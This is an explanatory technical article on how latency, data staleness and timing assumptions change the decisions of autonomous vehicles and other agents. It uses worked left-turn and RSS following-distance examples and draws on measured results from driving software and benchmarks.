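# How timing assumptions change the decisions of autonomous agents, and how to test for it

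## Where time enters an autonomous agent's decision

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots, drones and software agents built on language models. These agents act on information that is already somewhat old and rely on guesses about what other people and machines will do next. A timing assumption is anything a design takes for granted about when information arrives, when an action takes effect, or how fast others act. If such an assumption is off by a few tenths of a second, most of the agent's decisions stay the same, but a few reverse, and in traffic those reversals can cause a crash. Most research on the problem comes from automated driving, where engineers call the vehicle whose decisions they are studying the ego vehicle.

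### The sensing-to-action loop

Driving and robotics software typically repeats one cycle. Cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) record the scene. Perception software turns the recording into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and a prediction stage forecasts where each object will go. A planner then picks a maneuver and a path, a controller converts the path into steering and braking commands, and the vehicle carries them out. In the 2023 reference figures from *Defining temporal performance metrics on components*, published by the open-source driving project Autoware, the planner receives predictions and issues new trajectories ten times a second, and the controller issues commands 33 times a second.

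Latency is the time one stage, or a chain of stages, takes from input to output. End-to-end latency runs from an event in the world to the agent's physical response, but writers often use "latency" alone for a shorter span. In announcing a new way to score perception software, Carnegie Mellon University (2020) used the word for the delay between an event and the moment the perception system recognizes it, which leaves out planning and braking. *Temporal Consistency of Data and Information in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) defines actuator latency as the time between issuing a command and when it takes effect in the physical world.

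Latency also varies from one cycle to the next, and this variation is called jitter. Control systems need predictable timing, so engineers sometimes accept a longer delay to get a steadier one. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that holds each finished result until a fixed release time, which brings jitter close to zero.

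Staleness is the age of the information behind a decision at the moment the action takes effect. In communications theory, Yates and Kaul (2016), in *The Age of Information*, define the age of a receiver's information at time *t* as Δ(t) = t − u(t), where *u(t)* is the timestamp of the newest update the receiver holds. The age grows until a new update arrives, then drops to the time that update spent in transit. For an agent, the information also keeps aging during planning and actuation.

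Latency and staleness measure the same chain from opposite ends. Real-time engineers measure maximum reaction time forward from an event to the system's response, and maximum data age backward from an action to the data it was based on. Casini and colleagues cite a proof by Günzel and colleagues that the two maximums are equal once a system has warmed up.

The replanning period, the time between one decision and the next, is separate from the age of the data behind each decision. An agent can issue a new plan every tenth of a second while each plan uses data half a second old. The two combine when something unexpected happens, because an event just after a planning cycle begins must wait for the next one. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026), which replays a real rollover crash, therefore counts the delay after an event as the wait for the planning cycle plus that cycle's computing time. *Beyond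 Planning* (2026) shows the difference experimentally by giving a simulated car less and less frequent perception updates with latency at 0.1 s. At five updates a second, driving performance collapsed in a version that held its last command between updates, while the same network kept its driving score when a fast control path ran between them. Replanning can also follow events instead of a clock. The robot planner in *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026) makes a new plan when the estimated risk ahead warrants one, and a faster safety filter runs at 10 Hz in the meantime.

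The prediction horizon is how far ahead the agent forecasts the movement of others. If it is too short, the agent commits to a maneuver before its forecast covers the end of that maneuver. A related limit applies to how far ahead a controller plans its own path. In *Integrating Flow Matching and Model Predictive Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot controller that planned at most 1.8 s ahead could not always find a feasible path among obstacles, and one that planned 2.2 s ahead did better.

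### Three kinds of timing assumption

Timing assumptions concern how old the agent's information is, how quickly people respond, and how others' movement will develop. Distinguishing them is useful because a fix for one may not help with another.

The age of information matters even to software that only reports what it sees. In *Towards Streaming Perception*, Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) tested object detectors that score well on still frames by comparing their output with the scene at the time the output was due. The standard accuracy score fell from 38.0 to 6.2. Tracking, forecasting and better scheduling raised it to 17.8, and simulated unlimited computing power raised it only to 20.3. With slower agents, the gap is large enough to see. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had general-purpose AI models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a cone course at low speed. With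 GPT-6 Astra in control, the car typically rolled about 4 m between the last image the model saw and the acceptance of its next command.

Human response time, the time a person takes to begin reacting to a hazard, affects an agent's decision whenever the agent's safety depends on someone else. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) considers a car turning left with its view of oncoming traffic blocked. The turn is safe only if a driver who appears from behind the obstruction can brake in time. Even with an optimistic response time of 0.7 s, the analysis could guarantee safety only for oncoming traffic moving at 17 mph or less. The person may also be a remote operator whom the vehicle asks for help. For this case, *LAVQA* (2025) adds the operator's response time to the network delay and treats the sum as a single decision latency.

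An agent's assumptions about movement can be wrong even when its data is current. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw Autoware stop in the middle of a left turn on a green light and block the intersection. Its prediction module had assumed that a car on the cross street would keep its current speed, even though that car faced a red light. That mistake caused only a delay, but a wrong prediction can also lead to a collision. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), one of its driverless cars was turning left in June 2022 when a vehicle came toward it at about 40 mph in a 25 mph right-turn lane. The Cruise car predicted that the vehicle would turn right, into its path, and braked hard. The vehicle went straight and hit the Cruise car's rear quarter panel. The police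 found the speeding driver mostly at fault, and Cruise changed its prediction software.

### A left turn in numbers

A simplified left turn shows how each kind of assumption can change a decision. A car is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic at an intersection with no left-turn signal, and needs 5.0 s to clear the oncoming lane once it starts moving. This figure is plausible, since *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) settled on a 5 s gap for its simulated automated car by trial and error, after collisions at shorter gaps. It also cites 1,573 observations of human drivers in California, whose median accepted gap was 6 s.

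The agent goes if the oncoming car will take at least 5.0 s to arrive, and otherwise waits. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a catalog of driving behaviors, specifies the maneuver with this kind of threshold rule, and its threshold rises in poor visibility. Perception reports one oncoming car, 80 m away and traveling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph). At constant speed it will arrive in 80 / 15 = 5.33 s, so the agent goes.

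Now suppose the observation is 0.5 s old when the car starts to move. By then the oncoming car has covered another 7.5 m, so it is 72.5 m away and will arrive in 4.83 s. That is 0.17 s too soon, so going is the wrong decision. The result is the same whether the camera, the planner or the drivetrain caused the delay.

The delay would have done no harm if the agent had allowed for it. When the delay is known in advance, *Temporal Consistency of Data and Information in Cyber-Physical Systems* proposes extrapolating the sensor values to the moment the command takes effect. An agent that did this would have calculated 4.83 s and waited. The error came from the difference between the delay the design assumed and the delay that occurred. However, correcting for the data's age in this way requires an assumption about movement, in this case that the oncoming car held its speed during the half second.

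Suppose instead that the information is fresh but the oncoming driver accelerates at 1 m/s². The car then arrives when 15t + ½t² = 80, at t = −15 + √385, or about 4.62 s. The agent is again wrong to go, this time by 0.38 s, and faster computing would not have helped.

How serious these mistakes are depends on how quickly the other driver responds. In the case of the stale observation, the oncoming car needs to cover only 2.5 m less over the 5.0 s to avoid a conflict. A driver who starts braking 1.5 s after the turn begins can manage that with a gentle 0.4 m/s². (Liu and colleagues use 1.5 s for a driver surprised by an unexpected event and 0.7 s for one who expects to brake.) A driver who looks up only after 4 s would have to brake hard, at 5 m/s². An agent designed to count on the other car yielding might therefore make this turn many times without trouble while still depending on other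 drivers to pay attention.

### Decision margin and uneven sensitivity

The decision margin is how far the inputs can move before the agent's choice changes. In the example it is 5.33 − 5.0 = 0.33 s, which is equivalent to 5 m of distance, 1 m/s of speed, or a steady acceleration of 0.4 m/s² by the oncoming car. Errors in different inputs can combine to exceed this margin. If the information is 0.2 s old, the oncoming car arrives after 5.13 s, and if the car accelerates at 0.2 m/s², it arrives after 5.16 s, so neither error alone changes the correct decision. Together they reduce the arrival time to 4.97 s, which means the agent should have waited, but testing each error separately would not reveal this.

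A given delay therefore matters a great deal in some situations and not at all in others. In every row of the table, the oncoming car is moving at 15 m/s and the observation is 0.5 s old. Only the reported distance changes.

| Reported distance | Arrival time the agent calculates | True arrival time | Agent's choice | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 10.00 s | 9.50 s | go | go |
| 90 m | 6.00 s | 5.50 s | go | go |
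| 80 m | 5.33 s | 4.83 s | go | wait |
| 76 m | 5.07 s | 4.57 s | go | wait |
| 70 m | 4.67 s | 4.17 s | wait | wait |
| 40 m | 2.67 s | 2.17 s | wait | wait |

The choice is wrong only when the calculated arrival time falls between 5.0 and 5.5 s. Old information about an approaching car makes the gap look longer than it is, so it can make the agent turn when it should have waited, but never wait needlessly. Errors about acceleration can cause either mistake.

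Average performance can hide these failures. If calculated arrival times were spread evenly between 2 and 12 s, the half-second delay would make one decision in twenty wrong, and an overall score would average it with the nineteen that the delay did not affect. A test set with few gaps near 5 s might contain no failures.

Test results show similar narrow bands. Liu and colleagues ran Autoware through 91 versions of an unprotected left turn in simulation, three times each, and 7 of the 273 runs (2.6%) ended in a collision. All seven started with a time to collision between 0.40 and 1.11 s. No run that started above 1.64 s ended in a collision, and in those runs at least 4.2 s passed between one vehicle leaving the shared space and the other entering it. In the seven collisions the car was already braking, but too weakly, so this band shows where the car ran out of time rather than where its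 decision changed.

Another of their tests, in which a vehicle turns right across the car's path, comes closer to a flip. In one test case, Autoware crashed without braking when the time to collision was 1.25 s, but it braked and avoided the crash in the two repeat runs, at 1.26 to 1.28 s. The boundary is not clean, because the software did brake at 1.21 s in a different test case. Old sensor data cannot explain these results, since the testers bypassed perception and gave the planner the true positions of other vehicles. Added delay can also produce an abrupt change. The simulated cars in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (2026) coped with up to 100 ms of added delay and began to fail at around 150 ms.

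Long driving records have the same problem. Cruise counted one incident of the kind it described in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. This low rate does not measure how many of those turns came near the threshold.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

What happens after the agent decides determines whether a test can detect a timing error. An open-loop test scores decisions against a recording without letting them change what follows. In driving, this usually means replaying an expert's trip and, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes it, measuring how closely the software imitates the expert. In a closed-loop test, each decision changes the situation the agent faces next. For safety reasons, closed-loop tests are mostly run in simulation.

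The left turn can be run as an open-loop test, using a recording in which a human driver waited. If the agent goes, the oncoming car still drives past as recorded, and the agent loses points for straying from the human's path. It might lose about as many for setting off early on an empty road. The test can also miss the effect of latency, because a frame-by-frame replay can pause until the software finishes. The benchmark by Li and colleagues avoids the latency problem by letting the recorded video keep playing while the detector computes. It is still an open-loop test, so it measures how outdated the output is but not the consequences of acting on it.

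Acting late often leads to a harder situation. A car that brakes late is closer to the obstacle in the next cycle, with less margin for the next delay. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users and the ability to recover among the things open-loop tests cannot measure. Open-loop and closed-loop results can therefore differ. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) credits Dauner and colleagues with first showing systematically that scores for matching a recorded path do not predict closed-loop performance. Newer open-loop scores that take safety into account predict it better, although *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that they still sometimes rank systems in a different order from closed-loop tests.

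Closed-loop tests also make assumptions, since their results depend on the simulator's physics, the vehicle controller and the behavior of the simulated traffic. In the left turn, the agent's decision based on a stale observation would lead to a crash if the simulated oncoming driver never braked, but not if that driver always braked after 0.7 s.

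## How old the agent's information is when it acts

The left-turn example assumed that the car's information was half a second old. Measured ages on real vehicles range from about a quarter of a second, on a race car, to more than two seconds, on a van driven by a large AI model. Computing takes up only part of that time, and much of the rest is spent moving data between programs and waiting for the next cycle.

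### The path of one frame

Suppose the car ahead brakes just after a camera has taken a picture. No sensor records the braking until the next frame, which comes up to 33 ms later from a camera running at 30 frames a second and up to 100 ms later from a lidar that scans ten times a second. Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, treat this wait as one part of an automated car's reaction time, which they write as

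t_reaction = t_sensor + t_module + t_bubble

Here *t_sensor* is the wait for the next frame, *t_module* is the total computing time of all the stages, and *t_bubble* is the time the data waits because a stage is still processing earlier data. The sum ends at the driving decision, so it leaves out any delay in the brakes and steering.

Once captured, the frame has to reach the detection software. Autoware runs on ROS 2, an open-source system that passes messages between programs. ROS 2 converts each image or lidar scan into a standard format, copies it and converts it back at the other end, which takes longer for larger data. If messages arrive faster than a program can handle them, a queue of old ones builds up. *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022) describes a student and staff team that raced a driverless car for the Technical University of Munich. The team prevented this buildup by setting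 the queue length to one, so that each program always works on the newest message and skips the rest.

Detection turns the frame into a list of objects. On a vehicle with several kinds of sensor, data from the fast ones may have to wait for data from the slow ones. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, merges camera and lidar results ten times a second, the lidar's rate, although its cameras deliver 20 to 30 frames a second. Its planner takes roughly 100 ms per plan, so merging more often would only create a backlog. Merging at the lidar's rate doesn't delay the lidar data, but the car reacts later to objects that only its cameras can see.

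Tracking then links detections from successive frames to estimate how fast each object is moving. This adds a delay that measurements of the software's running time do not include, because a single frame cannot show that a car has started to brake. Liu, Wang and Zhao point out that algorithms may need many frames to register such a change.

Prediction and planning follow, and the planner may be partway through a cycle when the new data arrives. The actuators add the final delay. The Munich team compared the controller's target values with the car's actual values and estimated this delay at 60 ms on average.

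### Two measured breakdowns

He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, recorded timestamps inside Autoware on a full-scale vehicle during ten-minute runs. They measured the time from when sensor data entered the software to when the planner made its decision, leaving out sensor capture and actuation.

| Stage | Mean latency | Part spent moving data between programs |
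|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing of sensor data | 90.8 ms | 75.9 ms |
| Localization | 31.0 ms | 12.1 ms |
| Perception | 280.9 ms | 168.9 ms |
| Planning | 119.2 ms | 112.5 ms |
| Total | 521.9 ms | 369.5 ms |

Moving data took 71% of the total. The planner computed for only about 7 ms, so a faster planning algorithm would have saved almost nothing. The delay also limited the car to 7.5 position updates a second, because preprocessing and localization together took 122 ms on average, longer than the lidar's 100 ms cycle. When He and Shi replaced the messaging for localization with a block of shared memory in which new data overwrites old, the rate rose to 9.5. They estimate that the same change throughout the software would cut the mean total delay from 522 to 290 ms, but they applied it only to localization.

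The Munich race car's software was quicker, averaging 305 ms from sensor output to controller output when it found other cars by grouping lidar points into clusters, and 178 ms when it used radar. Including the actuators raises these figures to about 365 and 238 ms. Clustering took 89 ms, prediction 5 ms, planning 104 ms and control 6 ms, a total of 204 ms. That leaves about 100 ms of the lidar figure for tracking, data transport and waiting between programs that run at different rates. The lidar and radar detections of the same rival car also differ in age by about 130 ms, so a tracker that combined them without correcting for this would place the car in two positions at once.

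Neither total can be calculated from a message rate. Autoware's documentation gives reference values for how often its main components send messages, but none for response times.

### Crowded scenes and the slow tail

More objects require more computation, because a tracker has more detections to match with known objects and a planner has more predicted positions to check each candidate path against. Liu, Wang and Zhao found a strong correlation in Apollo between computing latency and the number of vehicles within 25 m. They also found that the detector's design makes the delay worse, because it outputs its results only after it has processed every object in the frame. The result for a car about to cause a collision is therefore delayed until the detector has processed all the harmless cars too.

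How closely objects are packed can affect detection time, even when their number stays the same. *ADPerf* (2025) moves the obstacles in recorded lidar scans closer together and measures the effect.

In *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) logged every sensor frame on Pony.ai's test cars over three months, covering more than 200 hours and 2,000 miles. Perception, mostly of lidar data, took 74% of the computing system's response time. The longest latencies typically came in heavy traffic and near-accidents. In several emergencies, the test car had to brake hard because lidar perception was late. In one, an SUV was crossing an intersection that the test car was about to enter.

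This is why the slowest few percent of cycles, which engineers call the tail, matter more than the mean. On He and Shi's vehicle the mean was 522 ms, but 5% of cycles took more than 789 ms, 1% took more than 1,037 ms, and the slowest took 1,418 ms. For a planner that runs ten times a second, a one-in-a-hundred delay occurs every ten seconds on average. Zhao and colleagues' data suggests that these delays cluster in the situations with the least time to spare. If they fell at random, most would do no harm, because nothing urgent is happening on most cycles.

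Liu, Wang and Zhao describe a commercial vehicle moving at 5.6 m/s (about 13 mph). At its average latency of 164 ms, it could avoid an obstacle 5 m away. At a tail latency of 740 ms, it could avoid only obstacles at least 8.3 m away. The vehicle would therefore hit an obstacle that appeared 7 m away if that cycle took 740 ms, though it would avoid the same obstacle at average latency.

Software changes can shorten the longest delays without a faster computer. The Munich planner stops searching when it nears its time limit and takes the best path found so far. Liu, Wang and Zhao modified Apollo to let results for the most dangerous objects go ahead of the others, and also changed the scheduling. Mean computing latency fell from 74 to 52 ms and the worst case from 203 to 124 ms.

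Still, Zhao and colleagues argue that neither the mean, the tail nor the maximum latency can show whether a vehicle reacts fast enough to be safe, because the same delay can be harmless or dangerous depending on the vehicle's speed, its braking distance and the traffic around it.

### Inference time and end-to-end latency

Large AI models make the question more pressing because they take much longer to run. Their developers usually publish inference time, the time the model itself takes to turn an input into an output. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how well inference time predicts the delay on a real vehicle. They installed publicly available driving models in an electric van with an onboard graphics processor. None could produce a plan within the van's 10 ms control step, so the controller followed each plan until the next one arrived. The researchers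 set a deadline of 1.2 s for a new plan.

DriveVA, the model with the highest benchmark score, seemed to meet it. Inference took 0.95 s in the laboratory and a median of 1.03 s while the van was driving. But the time from reading the newest camera frame to the finished plan had a median of 1.50 s, and all 622 plans took at least 1.40 s. Before inference began, adjusting the image to the model's expected viewpoint, compressing it and handing it over took 0.12 s. Decoding, further processing and publishing the plan then took another 0.34 s.

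The plan's information then kept aging while the van followed it. The software sampled frames only every 0.5 s and started on a new one only after the previous inference had ended, so plans arrived 1.5 s apart. The image behind each plan was about 1.5 s old when the plan arrived and about 3 s old when the next plan replaced it. The measured median age of the image behind the plan in use was 2.26 s, close to the midpoint of 2.25 s. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s in that test, the van moved 3.4 m in 2.26 s. At the 15 m/s of the left-turn example, a car would cover 34 m.

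Inference time alone is therefore enough to reject a model but not to accept one. The full delay is the inference time plus other delays, so a model that meets the deadline on inference time can still miss it once the other delays are added. Of six models measured on the van, five met the deadline on inference time, but only three met it on the full delay at the 95th percentile.

The gap between inference time and full delay also varied widely between models. LTF, an older model that uses three cameras, needed only 0.06 s for inference, but the median delay from the oldest of its three images to the plan was 0.77 s. Most of that delay came before inference, while the software waited for the last image to arrive. LTF's inference was about 17 times faster than DriveVA's, but its full delay was still about half as long.

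Inference was slower on the van than in the laboratory, even with the same model of graphics processor. With nothing else running, the models ReCogDrive and Alpamayo-1.5 were 22% and 39% slower on the van. With the van's usual software running, ReCogDrive's median inference time rose to 1.33 s, from 0.51 s in the laboratory, mainly because three display programs were using the processor. Sagmeister, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) warn in *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* that data logging can have a similar effect. A latency test therefore has to run with the same background programs as the deployed vehicle, and the recording needed for the test may itself slow the system down.

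On a 143 m route with one right turn, the three models that met the deadline completed 14 of 15 trips, while DriveVA and ReCogDrive, which missed it, completed none of ten. Other evidence makes it less clear that lateness caused the failures. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 ms, which Huang and colleagues agree is too little to explain its results. In an earlier test, DriveVA's safety driver took over seven times, and a rater who did not know which controller was in use attributed one takeover to an outdated command and four to bad plans. When the researchers delayed LTF's plans by an extra second, making them 2.34 s old at the median, LTF still completed all three trips. With two extra seconds, it failed both of its trips. At speeds up to 4 m/s on this short route, the deadline was stricter than necessary, and the age of DriveVA's plans probably does not fully explain its failures.

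The effect of an old plan also depends on how the controller uses it. A plan is a path, and a controller that knows the vehicle's current position can keep correcting toward it. If the controller repeats an old steering and speed command, any error grows until a new command arrives. In simulation, Huang and colleagues froze a model's camera images for up to 3 s at a time while still giving it fresh speed and position data, and collision rates stayed close to normal. When they repeated the last command whenever a plan missed a 500 ms deadline, a leading model collided on 80 to 90% of routes.

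### Timing learned from training data

A model can also depend on the interval between frames, which latency measurements don't show. Many detectors keep a memory of earlier frames and learn during training what a typical change from one frame to the next looks like. If the frames on a new vehicle come at a different interval, the learned relationship no longer holds, even if every frame arrives without delay.

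In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect with a detector distributed for use with Autoware. During training, the detector had updated its memory every 0.5 s, but the test vehicle's five cameras recorded a frame every 0.1 s. The researchers kept the model's weights and the recorded drive fixed and changed only how the memory worked. Every version reported objects ten times a second. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, places them more accurately and raises fewer false alarms.

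| Memory setting | Vehicle score | Pedestrian score |
|---|---|---|
| Updated every 0.1 s | 0.420 | 0.171 |
| Updated every 0.1 s, with timestamps stretched to 0.5 s | 0.409 | 0.203 |
| Newest entries updated every 0.1 s, with the memory covering 2 s | 0.437 | 0.230 |
| Updated every 0.5 s, as in training | 0.481 | 0.271 |

Updating the memory less often made the detector more accurate. Changing only the timestamps did not improve vehicle detection, and lengthening the period the memory covered produced little of the improvement. The pedestrian scores are less reliable because they are based on 293 labeled examples, compared with 9,676 for vehicles.

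A second detector instead reported that parked vehicles were moving. It updates an object's speed by dividing the change in position by the time between frames, so a 4 cm error in a parked car's position becomes a false speed of 0.08 m/s over half a second, but 0.4 m/s over a tenth of a second. With updates every 0.1 s, the detector's median speed estimate for parked vehicles was 0.41 m/s. With updates every 0.5 s, the false motion disappeared. When Zhu and colleagues kept the half-second images but labeled them as 0.1 s apart, the wrong timestamps alone made the parked vehicles appear to move at 1.90 m/s. In the left-turn example, an error of 1 m/s in the oncoming car's speed was enough to use up the decision margin.

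The study's headline result is that another detector's vehicle score on the five-camera vehicle rose from 0.041 to 0.420, but only part of that rise comes from timing. Adjusting the images to match the training cameras raised the score to 0.200, correcting for camera height raised it to 0.207, and updating the memory at the training interval raised it to 0.420. The study also tested how better detection affects driving, but it compared the original detectors with fully corrected ones, so those results do not show how much the frame interval alone changes a planner's decisions.

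### Compensating for delay

In the left-turn example, an agent that allowed for a known delay would have waited. The correction takes three steps. First, the sensor stamps each frame with its capture time. The software then calculates the delay *τ* from capture to action by adding the time already elapsed to an estimate of the time still needed for planning, transport and actuation. Finally, it predicts where each object will be when the agent acts. For an object captured at position *p* with velocity *v*, the simplest forecast is p + vτ.

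The vehicle's own position needs the same treatment, because the vehicle keeps moving while the planner computes. The Munich race car started each new plan from the point it would reach on the previous plan after the planner's average computing time of 104 ms. The slowest plan took 237 ms, so the car passed that plan's starting point 0.13 s before the plan was ready.

The position forecast for another vehicle goes wrong in three ways. If the software's estimate of the delay is off by *δ*, its estimate of the speed is off by *e*, and the object accelerates at *a* in the meantime, the error in position is approximately

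error ≈ vδ + eτ + ½aτ²

For a car moving at 15 m/s, each 0.1 s of error in the estimated delay shifts the forecast by 1.5 m, however long the delay is. The other two terms grow with the delay. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², the forecast is off by about 0.4 m after half a second, but by 7.7 m after the 2.26 s measured on the van. So compensation works well for short, steady delays and poorly for long ones.

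Errors in the estimated delay often start with the timestamp, which can make data seem newer than it is. If a sensor does not supply a timestamp, Autoware's measurements use the time the software received the data, which leaves out the time the data took to arrive from the sensor. The sensor drivers in He and Shi's study stamped the data just before publishing it, not when it was captured.

Variation in latency from cycle to cycle also causes errors, even when the agent allows for the correct average. In the left-turn example, suppose the oncoming car is reported 85 m away at 15 m/s, or 5.67 s from arriving. If the agent subtracts He and Shi's mean latency of 0.52 s, it calculates 5.15 s, which is above the 5.0 s threshold, and it turns. If that cycle actually takes 1.04 s, their 99th percentile, the car would arrive in 4.63 s and the agent should have waited. A steady delay of 1.04 s would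 have been safer in this case because the agent could have allowed for all of it.

Where in the chain the delay is corrected also matters, because data continues to age after the correction. Autoware can optionally compensate for delay in its tracking stage. When this option is on, the documentation calls for measuring the time from the tracker's output to the planner separately.

Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how well learned models can compensate for delay. Training can teach a model to extrapolate whatever is predictable over that time, but it cannot make up the loss when the best action depends on something that happened during the delay.

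### Scoring accuracy and delay together

Until 2020, benchmarks usually reported a detector's accuracy and speed separately, which left no clear way to choose between a slow, accurate detector and a fast, less accurate one. The streaming benchmark by Li and colleagues combined the two into one score. The detector that scores best falls between the fastest one and the one that is most accurate on still images. *FOVEA* (2021), which built on the benchmark, lists the parts of Li and colleagues' solution: a detector run at a carefully chosen image size, a scheduler that decides which frames to process, and a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating motion) that forecasts where each object will be.

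The scheduler can sometimes get fresher results by waiting for the next frame. Suppose frames arrive every 100 ms and detection takes 190 ms. When the detector finishes its first frame, the newest one is already 90 ms old. If it starts on that frame at once, the next result will be 280 ms old when it is ready. If it waits 10 ms for a new frame, the result will be only 190 ms old and will arrive 10 ms later.

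Later work has changed what a detector must do to score well. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) explains that if a detector cannot finish processing a frame before the next one arrives, the benchmark compares its output for the first frame with the true scene at the third, and the result for the second frame is missing. A detector that finishes in time only has to forecast one frame ahead. *DAMO-StreamNet* (2023) argues that this is too easy a test of forecasting and extends the comparison to several frames ahead.

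*Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) moves the test from flat images to 3D positions, which a planner needs. It also varies the latency at random and requires the detector to answer immediately at a series of moments while its next computation is still running. A detector tuned to one fixed delay loses its advantage under those conditions.

All these scores average over many objects, so a late report of a parked car can affect them as much as a late report of the one approaching the intersection. *Perceive What Matters* (2026) instead uses relevance to choose which frames to process. It separately counts how often the scheduler identifies an important frame and how often the system processes one, because the perception software can be too slow to handle a frame that the scheduler correctly picked.

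## How delay changes a safe distance and a stable response

An agent cannot forecast that the driver ahead is about to brake, so it has to leave enough room to react after the braking starts. The room it needs grows with its delay. Delay also affects the small corrections an agent makes all the time, because a correction based on old information can add to the error it was meant to remove.

### The RSS following distance

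Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules, written as formulas, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The simplest case in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) has two cars in one lane. The front car, moving at speed *w*, may suddenly brake at up to *B*. The rear car, moving at speed *v*, has a response time *ρ* before it starts braking, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b* or harder until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars do not collide even in this worst case.

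During the response time the rear car covers vρ + aρ²/2 and its speed rises to v + aρ. Braking from that speed takes another (v + aρ)²/(2b). The front car travels w²/(2B) before it stops. The rear car must not end up past the front car, so the gap has to be at least

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *ρ* has to cover the whole end-to-end latency, not just computing time.

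Suppose both cars are moving at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s².

| Response time | Rear car, before braking | Rear car, while braking | Front car, while braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10.3 m | 55.1 m | 25.0 m | 40.4 m |
| 1.0 s | 21.0 m | 60.5 m | 25.0 m | 56.5 m |
| 1.5 s | 32.3 m | 66.1 m | 25.0 m | 73.4 m |

With no delay, the distance would still be 25 m, because the formula assumes that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car. A response time of 1 s adds 31.5 m. The two-second rule for human drivers, which Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* page describes as an intuitive substitute for the calculation, gives 40 m at this speed, almost exactly the RSS distance for a response time of 0.5 s.

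The derivative of the distance with respect to response time shows what each extra moment of delay costs:

(v + aρ)(1 + a/b)

At ρ = 1 s, the derivative is 22 × 1.5 = 33 m/s, so another tenth of a second adds 3.3 m to the safe distance. If the rear car held its speed during the response time, the same tenth would add only 2 m. Assuming that the car accelerates adds distance in two ways. The car is moving at 22 m/s instead of 20 when the extra delay begins, and it gains more speed during the delay, which lengthens its braking distance. With *a* at half of *b*, every meter the car travels during the extra delay adds half a meter of braking. The front car's speed and braking affect the required gap but not how much it grows with delay, so they do not appear in the derivative.

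With He and Shi's mean latency of 522 ms as the response time in this example, the required gap is 41.1 m. With their 99th-percentile latency of 1,037 ms, it is 57.7 m, which is 16.6 m longer. Sensor and brake delays would add to both gaps.

### The cost of caution

RSS gives a formula but no agreed values to put in it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set them, because cautious values make the guarantee hold more often but also make the car harder to share a road with. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software library, suggests cautious starting values: a response time of 1 s for the ego vehicle and 2 s for everyone else, acceleration of up to 3.5 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The braking figures come from a rule of thumb taught in German driving schools.

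Assuming that the rear car may accelerate before it responds greatly increases the safe distance. For cars moving at 50 km/h with a response time of 2 s, Intel calculates a distance of 40 m if the rear car holds its speed and about 80 m if it may accelerate at 4 m/s². German drivers commonly leave 25 m at that speed. The longer distance allows for a car that speeds up from 50 to 79 km/h before its driver or software reacts. Intel suggests assuming that cars accelerate only up to the speed limit. If the limit were 50 km/h, the distance in this example would return to 40 m.

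An automated car's software has access to its planned acceleration, but Intel decided against using that value in the distance formula. The software would also have to account for unintended acceleration, such as from rolling downhill, and if the formula became law, the distance would apply regardless of the planned acceleration.

Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried something similar in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*. They replaced the maximum acceleration with the car's actual acceleration in the previous time step, if positive, and added a fixed gap for stopped traffic. In the example above, a car holding a steady 20 m/s with a response time of 1 s would then need 45 m plus the fixed gap, instead of 56.5 m. They tested the change on 6,146 car-following cases recorded in Shanghai, of which 223 were near-crashes. Cars using the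 modified distance drove faster on average and left smaller gaps than cars using the original. In most of the near-crashes, one of the modified controllers raised the mean minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 s. But the change made acceleration less stable, and they had to adjust both controllers they tested. A required gap that depends on the car's latest acceleration can change with it at every step, which assuming a fixed maximum acceleration avoids.

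The formula can also give too short a distance. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that it compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss an earlier collision when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose both cars are moving at 20 m/s, the rear car responds after 1 s and brakes at 8 m/s², and the front car brakes at only 4 m/s². With a = 2 m/s², the original formula requires a gap of 1.25 m. But the rear car gains 3 m on the front car during its response time and another 4.5 m before it slows to the front car's speed, so it needs a gap of 7.5 m. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for such cases and use whichever distance is longer.

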